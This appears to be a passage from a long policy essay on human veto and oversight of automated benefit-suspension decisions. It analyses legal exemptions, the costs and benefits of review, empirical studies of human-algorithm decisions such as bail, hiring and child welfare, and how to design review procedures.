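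| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | Whether the provider and deployer have met their oversight duties | A system people can oversee, plus competence, training, authority and support | The deployer may be in breach if it failed to equip the reviewer |

As written, every exempting test in the table rules out nominal review. But the deployer usually applies the test to itself first, and nobody may check its answer for years. The regulator's 2026 decision to fine Uber, for example, concerned events that began in 2018.

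Under an exempting law, the benefits agency has three choices. It can admit that the software decides, find a legal basis, and offer human intervention to everyone whose payment stops. It can pay caseworkers to examine 10,000 files a month. Or it can have a caseworker click through the list and record that a human took each decision. The third option is by far the cheapest, and it looks the same as the second in the agency's files. As long as nobody investigates, the law gives the agency an incentive to choose it, and the 1,000 people with wrong suspensions get neither a real check nor the safeguards that come with an admitted automated decision.

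Even honest review can leave people worse off under such a law. Suppose the caseworkers have training and authority and read every file, but catch only 100 of the 1,000 errors because the errors are hard to see. Their involvement would probably satisfy the regulators' guidelines on Article 22. The other 900 claimants would then lose the right under that article to contest an automated decision, even though the review had not helped them. They might still have an ordinary benefits appeal. This can happen because the tests concern how reviewers work, and the exemption assumes that working this way protects people.

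Colorado's list of rebuttal evidence has a similar weakness. A caseworker who vetoed 100 correct suspensions and none of the wrong ones would give the agency 100 decisions inconsistent with the output, but a catch rate of zero. The other factors make a successful rebuttal on that evidence unlikely, but a deployer could produce that record by setting its staff a quota of disagreements, without improving its decisions.

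Laws that impose oversight, such as the AI Act, don't exempt an agency that names a reviewer, so the agency has less reason to exaggerate what the reviewer does. It can still comply with little effort, by giving caseworkers a short training course and an authority they learn not to use, but the claimant keeps the Act's other protections.

The exempting laws differ in how much a deployer gains by claiming meaningful human involvement. An EU deployer that fails the test may have to stop taking the decisions, while a UK deployer can usually continue if it adds safeguards, so it has less reason to make a false claim. Colorado also makes a false claim riskier by placing the burden of proof on the deployer. The benefits agency could remove the incentive itself by giving every suspended claimant the safeguards it would owe for a fully automated decision, whether or not a caseworker reviewed the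 case. It would then gain no legal advantage by overstating what the caseworker did.

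## Deciding whether a human veto will improve the decisions

An agency that meets the legal tests still has to find out whether its reviewers improve the decisions. That depends on how many mistakes the system makes, how well the reviewers find them, and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### What a veto is worth

A veto prevents harm when the reviewer blocks a wrong proposal and causes harm when the reviewer blocks a correct one. Reviewing also costs money, whatever the reviewer decides. The net value of a veto is therefore:

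*(wrong proposals vetoed × loss avoided on each) − (correct proposals vetoed × loss caused by each) − (proposals reviewed × cost per review)*

Suppose the benefits agency's caseworkers have a catch rate of 60% and a false veto rate of 5%. A wrongful suspension causes €2,000 of harm, for instance through rent arrears and bank charges. Blocking a correct suspension costs €300 in overpaid benefit, and each review costs €10 in staff time. These figures are invented. The table shows the results for the model assumed so far, which makes 1,000 wrong proposals, and for a better model that makes only 100 wrong proposals.

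| | 1,000 of 10,000 proposals wrong | 100 of 10,000 proposals wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suspensions vetoed | 600, avoiding €1,200,000 | 60, avoiding €120,000 |
| Correct suspensions vetoed | 450, costing €135,000 | 495, costing €148,500 |
| Reviews | 10,000, costing €100,000 | 10,000, costing €100,000 |
| Net result | Gain of €965,000 | Loss of €128,500 |

The caseworkers are equally skilled in both columns. Their veto loses money in the second because there are few errors left to catch and more correct suspensions to block by mistake. The veto breaks even at about 206 wrong proposals in 10,000, so one that was worth having when the agency bought the model may not be after an upgrade.

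The result also depends on whether the caseworkers can tell wrong proposals from correct ones. If they vetoed 5% of the original list at random, they would catch 50 errors, block 450 correct suspensions and lose €135,000. A wrongful suspension costs much more than a wrongful veto, so a veto is worthwhile once the chance that the suspension is wrong exceeds about 13% (300 divided by 2,300).

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads financial documents. Checking an item is worthwhile only if the chance that the software is wrong exceeds the chance of an error remaining after review by more than the cost of review divided by the loss from an error. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) also counts the reviewer's mistakes, and weights false alarms and misses separately. Both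 rules can favour reviewing only some cases.

The table doesn't include harms that are hard to price, such as claimants' fear of opening the next letter. An average loss of €2,000 could also come from many claimants who borrow from a relative for a fortnight and a few who lose their homes. The agency pays for the reviews and the overpayments, while claimants bear most of the harm from wrongful suspensions. If the agency looked only at its own budget, it would see a monthly loss of €235,000 in the first column and might abolish a veto worth €965,000 overall.

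### Hiring managers and bail judges

An agency planning a veto doesn't yet know the veto's catch rate. The nearest evidence comes from studies of people who could go against a system's recommendations in their ordinary work, although most of them could override the system rather than simply veto its decisions.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call handling. The median worker left after 99 days, often after several weeks of paid training. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but let managers hire against the rating. Introducing the test lengthened job stays by about 25%.

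Using data on 91,000 hires, Hoffman and colleagues then counted how often each of 445 managers hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. When a manager's rate of such exceptions was one standard deviation higher, new workers stayed 6 to 7% less time. Output per hour, available for about a quarter of hires, showed no sign that managers were accepting shorter tenure to get faster workers.

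This was not an experiment. The data did not show who had received a job offer, so some apparent exceptions may have been yellow applicants hired after every green one had declined. Hoffman and colleagues partly addressed this problem by looking at applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired in a later month. Those rated green or yellow stayed roughly 12 to 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. The managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

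Bail judges, who decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, did no better on average. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large US city. A risk score recommended release or detention, and the judges went against it in 18% of cases. The law allowed them to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again, which gave the researchers a clear standard for a good decision.

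Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so Angelova and colleagues could estimate this by extrapolating from judges who released nearly everyone. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, to separate bad predictions from a preference for releasing more or fewer people.

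Judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. In a survey, these judges gave more weight than the weaker judges to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, and less to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

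An agency can't simply recruit the good 10% of judges. The better judges were similar to the rest in demographics and years of experience, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the good ones, even with an average of about 600 cases each.

The benefits agency could apply a demanding test based on Angelova and colleagues' comparison. Its caseworkers block 1,050 proposed suspensions a month, 600 of which would have been wrong. The agency could instead raise the model's threshold until it proposed 1,050 fewer suspensions. If at least 600 of the dropped proposals were wrong, the higher threshold would match the caseworkers' results without any reviews. This would work if the errors were mostly borderline cases, but it would prevent few of the errors caused by another person's wage on a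 claimant's record, because those can produce a very high score.

Bail judges are also an imperfect comparison for caseworkers. They usually decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, and hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. A caseworker who can phone an employer has a better chance of learning information that isn't in the model's data.

Algorithms do not always make better decisions than judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a randomised trial in which a judge received a risk tool's recommendations in some cases and not in others. The recommendations did not make the judge's cash-bail decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model would have made them worse. An agency therefore needs to test its own model against its own staff before assuming that either is better.

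### Child-welfare workers who saw the wrong scores

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used a technical fault to study how people respond when a system is wrong. Workers on a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, and they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate calls with the highest predicted risks. The software had miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so the researchers could compare the scores that workers saw with the scores the model should have produced.

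The workers did not investigate 34% of all the calls flagged as mandatory, in effect vetoing those flags. They vetoed mistaken flags more often, as they should, but the rate was only modestly higher, at 43%.

They were much better at noticing when the score understated the risk. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated calls with understated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated calls.

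This better result doesn't apply to the benefits agency, whose caseworkers see only the claimants the model has flagged. The hotline workers could correct a score that was too low because every call reached them. The relevant evidence for the agency is the modest gap between 43% and 34%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could still consult the call and the county's records, which held correct versions of the miscalculated inputs. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed, so new staff trained alongside it might do worse. The study examined past decisions and could not test these explanations. A score counted as wrong in the study if it differed from the model's intended output, whether or not it was wrong about the child.

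Two randomised trials have since found benefits from giving child-protection staff a score. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a trial with 4,681 observations, found that giving workers access to an algorithm cut hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%, and that workers did not follow it mechanically. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo) reports a trial that randomised 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors saw a score, services and foster placements went more often to the children at highest predicted risk, and later maltreatment referrals fell.

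Both trials compare staff who had a score with staff who did not, so they are good evidence for giving caseworkers a model. But to justify a veto, an agency needs to compare decisions made by the model and a reviewer together with decisions made by the model alone.

### Experiments that test the person, the AI and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference in standard deviations), but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.23). For decisions between fixed options, the kind a veto involves, the second figure was −0.27.

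Much depended on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
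| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an agency that buys a model because its staff make poor decisions should expect the same staff to be poor at vetoing the model's proposals.

Studies of newer, generative AI show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code these studies, and by October 2026 had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

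*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at questions on which an AI had low confidence, where human help should matter most. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance. People who saw a wrong AI answer adopted it more often than not.

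This may be partly because people and AI often rely on the same information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models what happens when a person treats overlapping evidence as independent, a mistake called correlation neglect. For example, a caseworker might read a wage record that the model has already used and take it as confirmation of the model's result. If the record belongs to someone else, it will mislead both the caseworker and the model.

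These averages should make an agency doubtful about a veto, but they don't show whether one would help that agency. The results vary widely, and measures such as accuracy count every error equally, although some of the agency's errors cost more than others. If 400 of 10,000 proposals were wrong, its caseworkers would correct 240 errors and introduce 480, so the decisions would be less accurate than the model's own. The veto would still be worth €236,000, because the errors it removed would cost more than the ones it introduced.

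### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee an algorithm's decisions, an ability most research finds they lack. Governments adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to pick out the bad predictions. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

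Green also argues that ineffective oversight is itself harmful, because it makes a flawed system look safe and shifts blame to front-line staff. When a facial recognition match led to the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigation. Green would object even to perfect reviewers, because they would make it harder to oppose a system that no agency should use.

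Green argues that agencies should fix or abandon an algorithm that they trust only with frequent overrides. The running example supports fixing it, because halving the model's errors from 1,000 to 500 would prevent €1,000,000 of harm a month. That is slightly more than the veto achieves, before subtracting the cost of the repair.

Green proposes replacing blanket oversight rules with a two-stage institutional review. The agency must first explain in writing why using the algorithm is acceptable at all, and show how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can do most of the work. In mixed cases, people should decide unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps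 them. An agency that plans to rely on reviewers must also test whether they can do the job, first in experiments with lay people and then with practitioners, and keep monitoring the reviewers after launch.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the justification, and the agency can't use the algorithm without approval. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

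Green's claim about human ability is too broad to apply directly to the benefits agency. Much of the evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will miss court. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish prediction from diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle establish the fact in question. Deciding whether a wage belongs to a claimant is a diagnostic task, and checking may take one phone call. Caseworkers who check therefore have an advantage the bail judges lacked. None of the field studies above measured a catch rate for this kind of work.

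The argument about false reassurance is harder to answer, because it applies even to a fairly good veto. A catch rate of 60% leaves 400 people a month wrongly suspended, and a minister could still tell them that a caseworker had checked every case. Institutional review would at least force the agency to publish that rate, but it would be slow, and a council might approve a bad system. Approval in advance also can't identify which claimant has someone else's wages on file, so the agency would still need a way to correct individual cases. Green does not propose simply removing human oversight. The most useful part of the proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency, which must show that its reviewers catch errors before it relies on them.

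### Individual justice, dignity and responsibility

Some defenders of human judgement would keep the caseworker even if the calculation showed a loss. Reuben Binns, whose work Green cites, argues that individual justice requires human judgement in decisions that involve ethical and contextual analysis. On this view, people are entitled to a decision based on their own circumstances. A model can use only the circumstances in its data, so it gives two claimants with identical records the same score. Suppose one of them is over the savings limit for a fortnight because she is holding money for her sister's funeral. A caseworker with discretion could hear her explanation and delay the decision.

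Arguments from dignity and responsibility also support keeping a human in the decision. Green cites research in which people described being evaluated by an algorithm as dehumanising. People can also ask a human decision-maker for reasons and hold that person to account for them. These arguments don't depend on the caseworker being more accurate than the model, so the meta-analyses can't refute them.

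But these arguments require a person to do more than sign the file. If a caseworker just clicks through the list, the claimant gets no individual attention and nobody can properly answer for the decision. Wilson and colleagues cite Eggert's work on military AI, which identifies dignity and responsibility as problems for the popular notion of meaningful human control.

The system's recommendation can also change how people use their discretion. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and lay people to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. The results are consistent with the idea that a recommendation protects judges from blame for mistakes. If so, recommendations weaken the responsibility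 that the argument for human judgement depends on.

Greater public scrutiny did not improve decisions in another bail study. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but defendants' pretrial misconduct barely changed.

The case for individual justice is strongest where an official has real discretion, for example over whether a suspension would cause undue hardship. It is weaker where the only issue is whose wage is on the record, because the claimant mainly needs the right answer. Green also cites Aziz Huq's work to suggest that a general right to a human decision may be inadvisable.

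A reviewer's mistakes may also harm someone. When a bail judge overrides a recommendation to release, a person who would have caused no trouble may go to jail, and the fact that a human made the decision is little comfort to them. The benefits agency's veto can only spare claimants, so a mistaken veto costs public money but doesn't stop anyone's income. A veto that can only help the person affected is easier to defend on grounds of individual justice than a general power to override.

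### When the model is better than the caseworkers

Suppose the agency has the better model, which makes 100 wrong proposals in 10,000. The veto then produces a net loss of €128,500 a month, or €12.85 for each claimant on the list, but it still prevents 60 wrongful suspensions. An agency could reasonably decide that preventing those suspensions and having a person look at every case are worth that amount. It should then defend the veto as something it owes claimants rather than as a way to reduce total losses.

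The agency would also have to make sure that claimants receive the individual consideration it is paying for. If caseworkers spend their €10 of time confirming the score, the individual-justice argument is no reason to keep them. The agency could do more for claimants by giving caseworkers fewer files and time to ask about circumstances that aren't in the model's data.

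## Designing the veto: timing, default, scope and who can overrule it

An agency that decides to keep a veto must choose when it applies, what happens if nobody uses it, how much the reviewer may change and who can undo the reviewer's decision. Even choices that look like details of office procedure can affect many people. In 2025, a change to the order of checks in one British office helped stop payments to thousands of eligible families.

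### Before or after the payment stops

The office belonged to HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit. Claimants must normally live in the UK, so HMRC used airline passenger data to find people who seemed to have moved abroad. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes what happened.

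In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff searched payroll tax records for signs that claimants still worked in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. Those staff were not available for the full rollout in August 2025, and HMRC thought the check was too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. It moved the check to the end of the process, suspended 23,794 payments and asked the claimants to prove where they lived.

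HMRC later confirmed 59% of them as eligible. Some had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home by road from Ireland, so the data contained no return flight. The 59% may be somewhat too high, because HMRC had started letting people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. When HMRC brought back a simpler version of the payroll check, it automatically reinstated 5,327 payments. It could have spared many of those families a suspension by running a payroll check first, as it had in the pilot.

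HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not automated these decisions, since staff suspended each payment manually. But the payroll record, the evidence most likely to reveal a mistake, came into the process only after the payment had stopped. A designer has to plan when the evidence will be available as well as when the reviewer will act.

Suspending first saves money when most of the flagged people are ineligible, as 61% of enquiries found in the pilot, but waiting would have cost little. About 9,000 people in the 2025 rollout proved ineligible, and paying them for four more weeks at the 2026–27 rate for one child, £27.05 a week, would have cost roughly £1 million. Larger families would raise that figure, but HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million. Since March 2026, HMRC has run the payroll check first and given claimants a month to prove their eligibility before suspending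 payments.

Letting the system act before a person reviews the decision is easier to justify when delay is dangerous and the action is easy to reverse, as when a bank blocks a card payment that looks like theft and phones the customer. Some deployers review afterwards because they have too many decisions, and they check only a sample. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns that reviewing a sample may find harm only after it has happened and may miss errors in cases outside it.

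### When nobody acts

A default that protects claimants can cost more than one that doesn't. In the month when the benefits agency's staff are out with influenza, a gate, which waits for approval, leaves 9,000 people overpaid, while a switch, which acts without waiting, wrongly suspends 1,000. Each overpayment costs €300 and each wrongful suspension €2,000, so the gate costs €2.7 million and the switch €2 million.

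But a gate usually only delays a correct suspension. If the €300 is one month's overpayment, holding the whole list for a week costs about €630,000. Assuming a wrongful suspension does its damage quickly, the gate stays cheaper than the switch for about 22 days. The agency also bears the cost of a delay and can end it by finding more staff, whereas claimants can do nothing about an unstaffed office. The agency therefore has good reason to choose a gate and set itself a deadline well short of 22 days.

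A switch suits decisions that cannot wait, or that are harmless and too numerous to approve one by one. But a reviewer who studied a case and let it pass leaves the same record as one who never looked at it. Baum and Laux consider watchful non-intervention a large part of effective oversight, so an agency with a switch should give reviewers a way to record that they looked at a case and chose not to intervene.

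Claimants may also fail to respond. HMRC ended the benefit of people who did not answer its letter within a month. Some had presumably left the country, but others may have moved house or given up on the form, which had 14 pages and more than 70 questions for travellers to most European countries. In the second rollout, HMRC followed up with calls and texts. Not replying is weak evidence that someone has lost their entitlement, and a system that treats it as proof will cut off people who have trouble with post or paperwork.

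### What the reviewer may change

A reviewer who can only block is the easiest to supervise, since a mistaken veto stops nobody's income.

If the reviewer may replace a decision as well as veto it, the replacement needs its own check. A caseworker who replaces a suspension with a wrongly calculated reduction harms the claimant, and no one else reviews that decision.

Letting the reviewer correct the inputs, for example by moving a misfiled wage to the right person's record, can do the most good because it removes the cause of the error. But a reviewer who dislikes the result could change the data until the model produces a different one, so the software should keep the old value, the new value and the document that supports the change.

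Sending a case back for more information makes sense when the file is incomplete, but it can become a way to avoid deciding. The request needs a time limit, and the payment should continue in the meantime.

Stopping the whole system is a more drastic power. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able, as appropriate, to halt it in a "safe state". A factory robot may be in a safe state once its arm stops moving, but at the agency payments must continue and suspensions must wait, because a halt that froze the payment run would hurt every claimant.

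The director holds this power at the agency, but caseworkers will usually notice a faulty wage feed first. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, recommends giving operators "stop-the-line" authority, which lets them pause the entire system over a suspected systemic fault without fear of reprisal. The agency could afford a false alarm, because holding the entire list for a day costs at most about €90,000 in overpayments, the equivalent of 45 wrongful suspensions.

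### Who can overrule a veto

Poland's public employment service used a profiling algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. These managers had in effect overruled the advisers in advance, and a log of individual cases would show only that the advisers had agreed with the algorithm.

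Software can also overrule a veto unintentionally. If a caseworker blocks a suspension in March and the model proposes it again in April from the same wage record, the veto has lasted one month. The claimant then depends on a second caseworker catching the same error. A veto should stay in force until there is new evidence.

Someone needs the power to overrule a veto, since reviewers make mistakes and a few may block everything. The EDPS checklist calls for a documented tie-breaker procedure for disagreements between two overseers or between an overseer and a "high-confidence" system, with escalation to senior management where necessary. Relying on the system's confidence is risky because a wage filed under the wrong number can produce a very high score, so the agency would be escalating some of the vetoes it most needs. New evidence about the claimant is a better ground for reopening a case.

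Reasons help the agency learn from vetoes, and the EDPS briefing notes that operators might have to explain why they rejected an output. But if only vetoes require an explanation, approving becomes easier than vetoing, which is the incentive problem Sterz and colleagues identified. The agency can ask for one line for either decision, naming the record the caseworker checked. Whoever overrules a veto should write a longer explanation, because they are removing a protection from the claimant.

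### Systems that may never reject

A one-sided veto lets software act alone only in the affected person's favour. The system may grant a request or queue it for a human, but it may never refuse one on its own. The benefits agency's gate is one-sided because the software can leave a payment running but only a caseworker can stop it.

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) applies a stricter version to humanitarian aid. Its software builds a queue for human review. It doesn't grant aid by itself either, and "it may not reject anyone on its own". The software scores each household on seven criteria, weighted by a model of how people think scarce aid should be shared. It then predicts what different aid plans would achieve and fills the budget with those that deliver the most benefit per dollar. A person judges the queue and can veto its contents or ask why a household is in it. Nowak treats the ban on automatic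 rejection as a hard constraint because of earlier welfare scandals, including Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair.

The evidence for AllotNet comes from a simulation. Nowak invented a population with known moral preferences, generated 5.6 million sessions in which its members made choices about aid, and tested whether the model could recover the preferences from the choices. The model passed all sixteen checks and put the seven criteria in the right order. In a simulated aid programme, the planner achieved 99.4% of the benefit possible for a planner with full knowledge of the simulated world.

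Nowak acknowledges that the test favoured the model, because the invented people weighed the criteria in the same mathematical form that the model assumes. Nowak has not yet trained the model on real judgements or built the screen that would explain decisions to field staff. AllotNet therefore shows that a small, readable model can recover preferences planted in simulated data. Nowak has not tested whether human reviewers would catch the model's mistakes or whether fewer people would wrongly go without aid.

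The simulation also shows how a system can exclude people without rejecting them. Of 400,000 simulated households, 272,508 could not meet their basic needs. The budget paid for plans for 109,650, and the rest had no plan. Among the 1,000 households with the highest scores, only 384 received one. The other 616 were slightly worse off, but their needs cost more to meet, with a median of $163 a month against $105. The planner gives the same credit for closing a given relative shortfall whether a household has two members or eight, but the cost rises with household size, so it tends to pass over large families. One household that lacked 97% of what it needed got nothing, while another that lacked 6% received a $40 plan.

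A reviewer who vetoes entries in such a queue can remove households but can't add those that were left out. For that, the reviewer would also need the power to move a case up. Nowak says that reviewers must know the queue is ordered by how cheaply aid can meet each need, and that a programme that objects to the result needs an explicit fairness constraint.

Delay can do similar harm. Suppose the benefits agency also lets software grant new claims. Of 10,000 claims a month, the software grants 8,000 and queues 2,000 for caseworkers, who can decide only 1,500. After six months, 3,000 people are waiting, neither refused nor paid. If caseworkers always take the highest-ranked claims first, they may never reach those at the bottom.

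A one-sided rule therefore protects existing claimants much better than new applicants, who receive nothing while they wait. An agency can reduce this harm by reviewing claims in order of arrival and making provisional payments to applicants who have waited too long. Sending only some cases to a reviewer would also shorten the queue, and the next section discusses how to choose them.

### Two reviewers

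Article 14(5) of the AI Act bars deployers from acting on a remote biometric identification result, such as a match between a face in a crowd and a watch list, until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception could cover many of the most likely users.

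The Act's recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, makes the two-person verification duty less demanding than it sounds. The two people may come from different organisations, one of them may be the system's operator, and automatic logging of their separate verifications by the system can be enough. The recital doesn't say that the first person's answer must be hidden from the second.

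This rule does not cover the benefits agency's model, but the EDPS checklist recommends more than one independent overseer for decisions with serious effects, such as withdrawing funds.

Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm an action, so either can block it. An agency could instead require both to agree before a veto counts. Suppose two caseworkers each veto 60% of wrong decisions and 5% of correct ones, and their mistakes are independent. If either can veto, a wrong decision gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so they catch 84%. If both must agree, they catch only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. However, requiring agreement also reduces the share of correct decisions they veto from 9.75% to 0.25%.

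| Rule | Wrong suspensions vetoed, of 1,000 | Correct suspensions blocked, of 9,000 | Net monthly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 600 | 450 | €965,000 |
| Two reviewers, either can veto | 840 | about 878 | €1,216,750 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to veto | 360 | about 23 | €513,250 |

The last column uses the earlier losses and adds €10 for each of 20,000 reviews when there are two reviewers. Letting either caseworker veto is best here because a missed error costs far more than an unnecessary veto. A manager who requires a supervisor to approve every veto has adopted the rule in the third row, perhaps without realizing it. If the supervisor is as skilled as the caseworkers, this rule allows 240 more wrongful suspensions a month than a single caseworker would.

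Requiring agreement makes more financial sense when errors are rare. With the better model, which makes only 100 wrong proposals, adding a second caseworker who opens only the vetoed files reduces the monthly loss from €128,500 to about €41,000, but the two caseworkers catch 36 errors instead of 60.

All this assumes that the caseworkers make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if both see the same score. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form their own judgement alongside a system from people who use the system to form their judgement, and say that a human's value as an independent check often depends on this difference. Two caseworkers who both start from a score of 0.97 will tend to check the same files less carefully.

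Suppose 500 of the errors have middling scores that make caseworkers look closely, and each caseworker catches 90% of them. The other 500 have very high scores, and each caseworker catches 30%. Each still catches 60% overall, but when either can veto, the pair catches 495 of the first group and 255 of the second, or 750 in total instead of 840. If both caseworkers followed the score, they would catch the same 600 errors, and the second caseworker would catch no additional ones.

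More generally, let *r* be the correlation between the two caseworkers' catches, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always catch the same errors. When either can veto, the pair's catch rate is:

*0.84 − 0.24r*

If their false vetoes overlap to the same degree, the second caseworker is worth the extra €100,000 a month only when *r* is below about 0.72. At that value, the pair catches about 668 errors in 1,000.

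The order of work affects this overlap. The EDPS briefing describes two arrangements. In sequence, the second person reviews the first person's decision, which allows for reflection. In parallel, both judge the case without knowing the other's answer, which encourages independent thinking. At the agency, a second caseworker who receives only approved files already knows what the first decided. Sending the 1,050 vetoed files too would prevent this and costs just €10,500 a month. The score would still influence the second caseworker unless the software hid it as well.

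### A specification for the agency's veto

The agency should start with one caseworker per case and test whether a second helps before paying for one, although the EDPS checklist points towards two from the outset. The agency can adjust the time and backlog limits below, but it should keep the 14-day limit well under 22 days, when waiting starts to cost more than suspending everyone.

| Situation | What the software does | What managers do |
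|---|---|---|
| The model proposes a suspension | Marks the case "pending" and keeps paying | Give the caseworker the wage records and the employer's contact details |
| The caseworker decides | Accepts "approve" or "veto" with one line naming the record checked, and stops the payment only after "approve" | Set no targets for either answer |
| Nobody decides within 14 days | Keeps paying and alerts the operations manager | Assign a caseworker that day |
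| More than 500 cases are over 14 days old | Accepts no new proposals from the model | Add staff or leave the model paused |
| The file is incomplete | Allows one return for information, lasting up to 10 days, and keeps paying | Try to reach the claimant by at least two routes, and never treat silence as proof |
| A record is wrong | Stores the old value, the new value and the supporting document, then runs the model again | Have a second employee confirm the correction |
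| A smaller payment may be right | Records a veto and opens a separate case | Send it to staff who calculate awards |
| The model repeats a vetoed proposal | Rejects the proposal unless the evidence has changed | Review repeated proposals for faulty data |
| A team leader wants to overrule a veto | Requires new evidence and a written reason, and shows both to the caseworker | Let the caseworker refer the dispute to the director before the payment stops |
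| A caseworker suspects a wider fault | Holds every pending suspension and keeps paying | The director decides within one working day whether to resume, and nobody penalises a false alarm |
| The agency tests a second caseworker | Hides the score and each caseworker's answer from the other until both have decided, and lets either veto | Keep the second caseworker if the pair catches at least 670 of 1,000 known errors |

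A suspended claimant can still appeal, and the software should attach the caseworker's reason and the checked record to the appeal file.

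## Choosing which decisions reach a human

Under the specification above, a caseworker decides all 10,000 proposed suspensions. If each of those €10 reviews takes 12 minutes, the work takes 2,000 hours a month. If the agency has 400 hours, it can either look at every file quickly or check some properly and let the software decide the rest.

### Spending 400 review hours

If caseworkers divide 400 hours equally among the files, they have 2.4 minutes for each, which is enough to compare two names but not to phone an employer. If they catch 20% of the 1,000 wrong suspensions at that speed, they catch 200. They could instead spend 12 minutes on each of the 2,000 cases where the model's predictions are least certain. If those cases include 600 of the wrong suspensions and the longer check catches 60% of them, the caseworkers catch 360.

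| How the agency spends 400 hours | Files opened | Minutes per file | Errors in those files | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 10,000 | 2.4 | 1,000 | 200 |
| A random sample | 2,000 | 12 | about 200 | about 120 |
| The least certain cases | 2,000 | 12 | 600 | 360 |
| 1,800 uncertain cases and 200 random ones from the confident group | 2,000 | 12 | about 550 | about 330 |

With these catch rates, reviewing the least certain cases catches more errors than a quick look at every case only if more than a third of all errors are in that uncertain group. An agency can check that share in past cases before it commits its staff.

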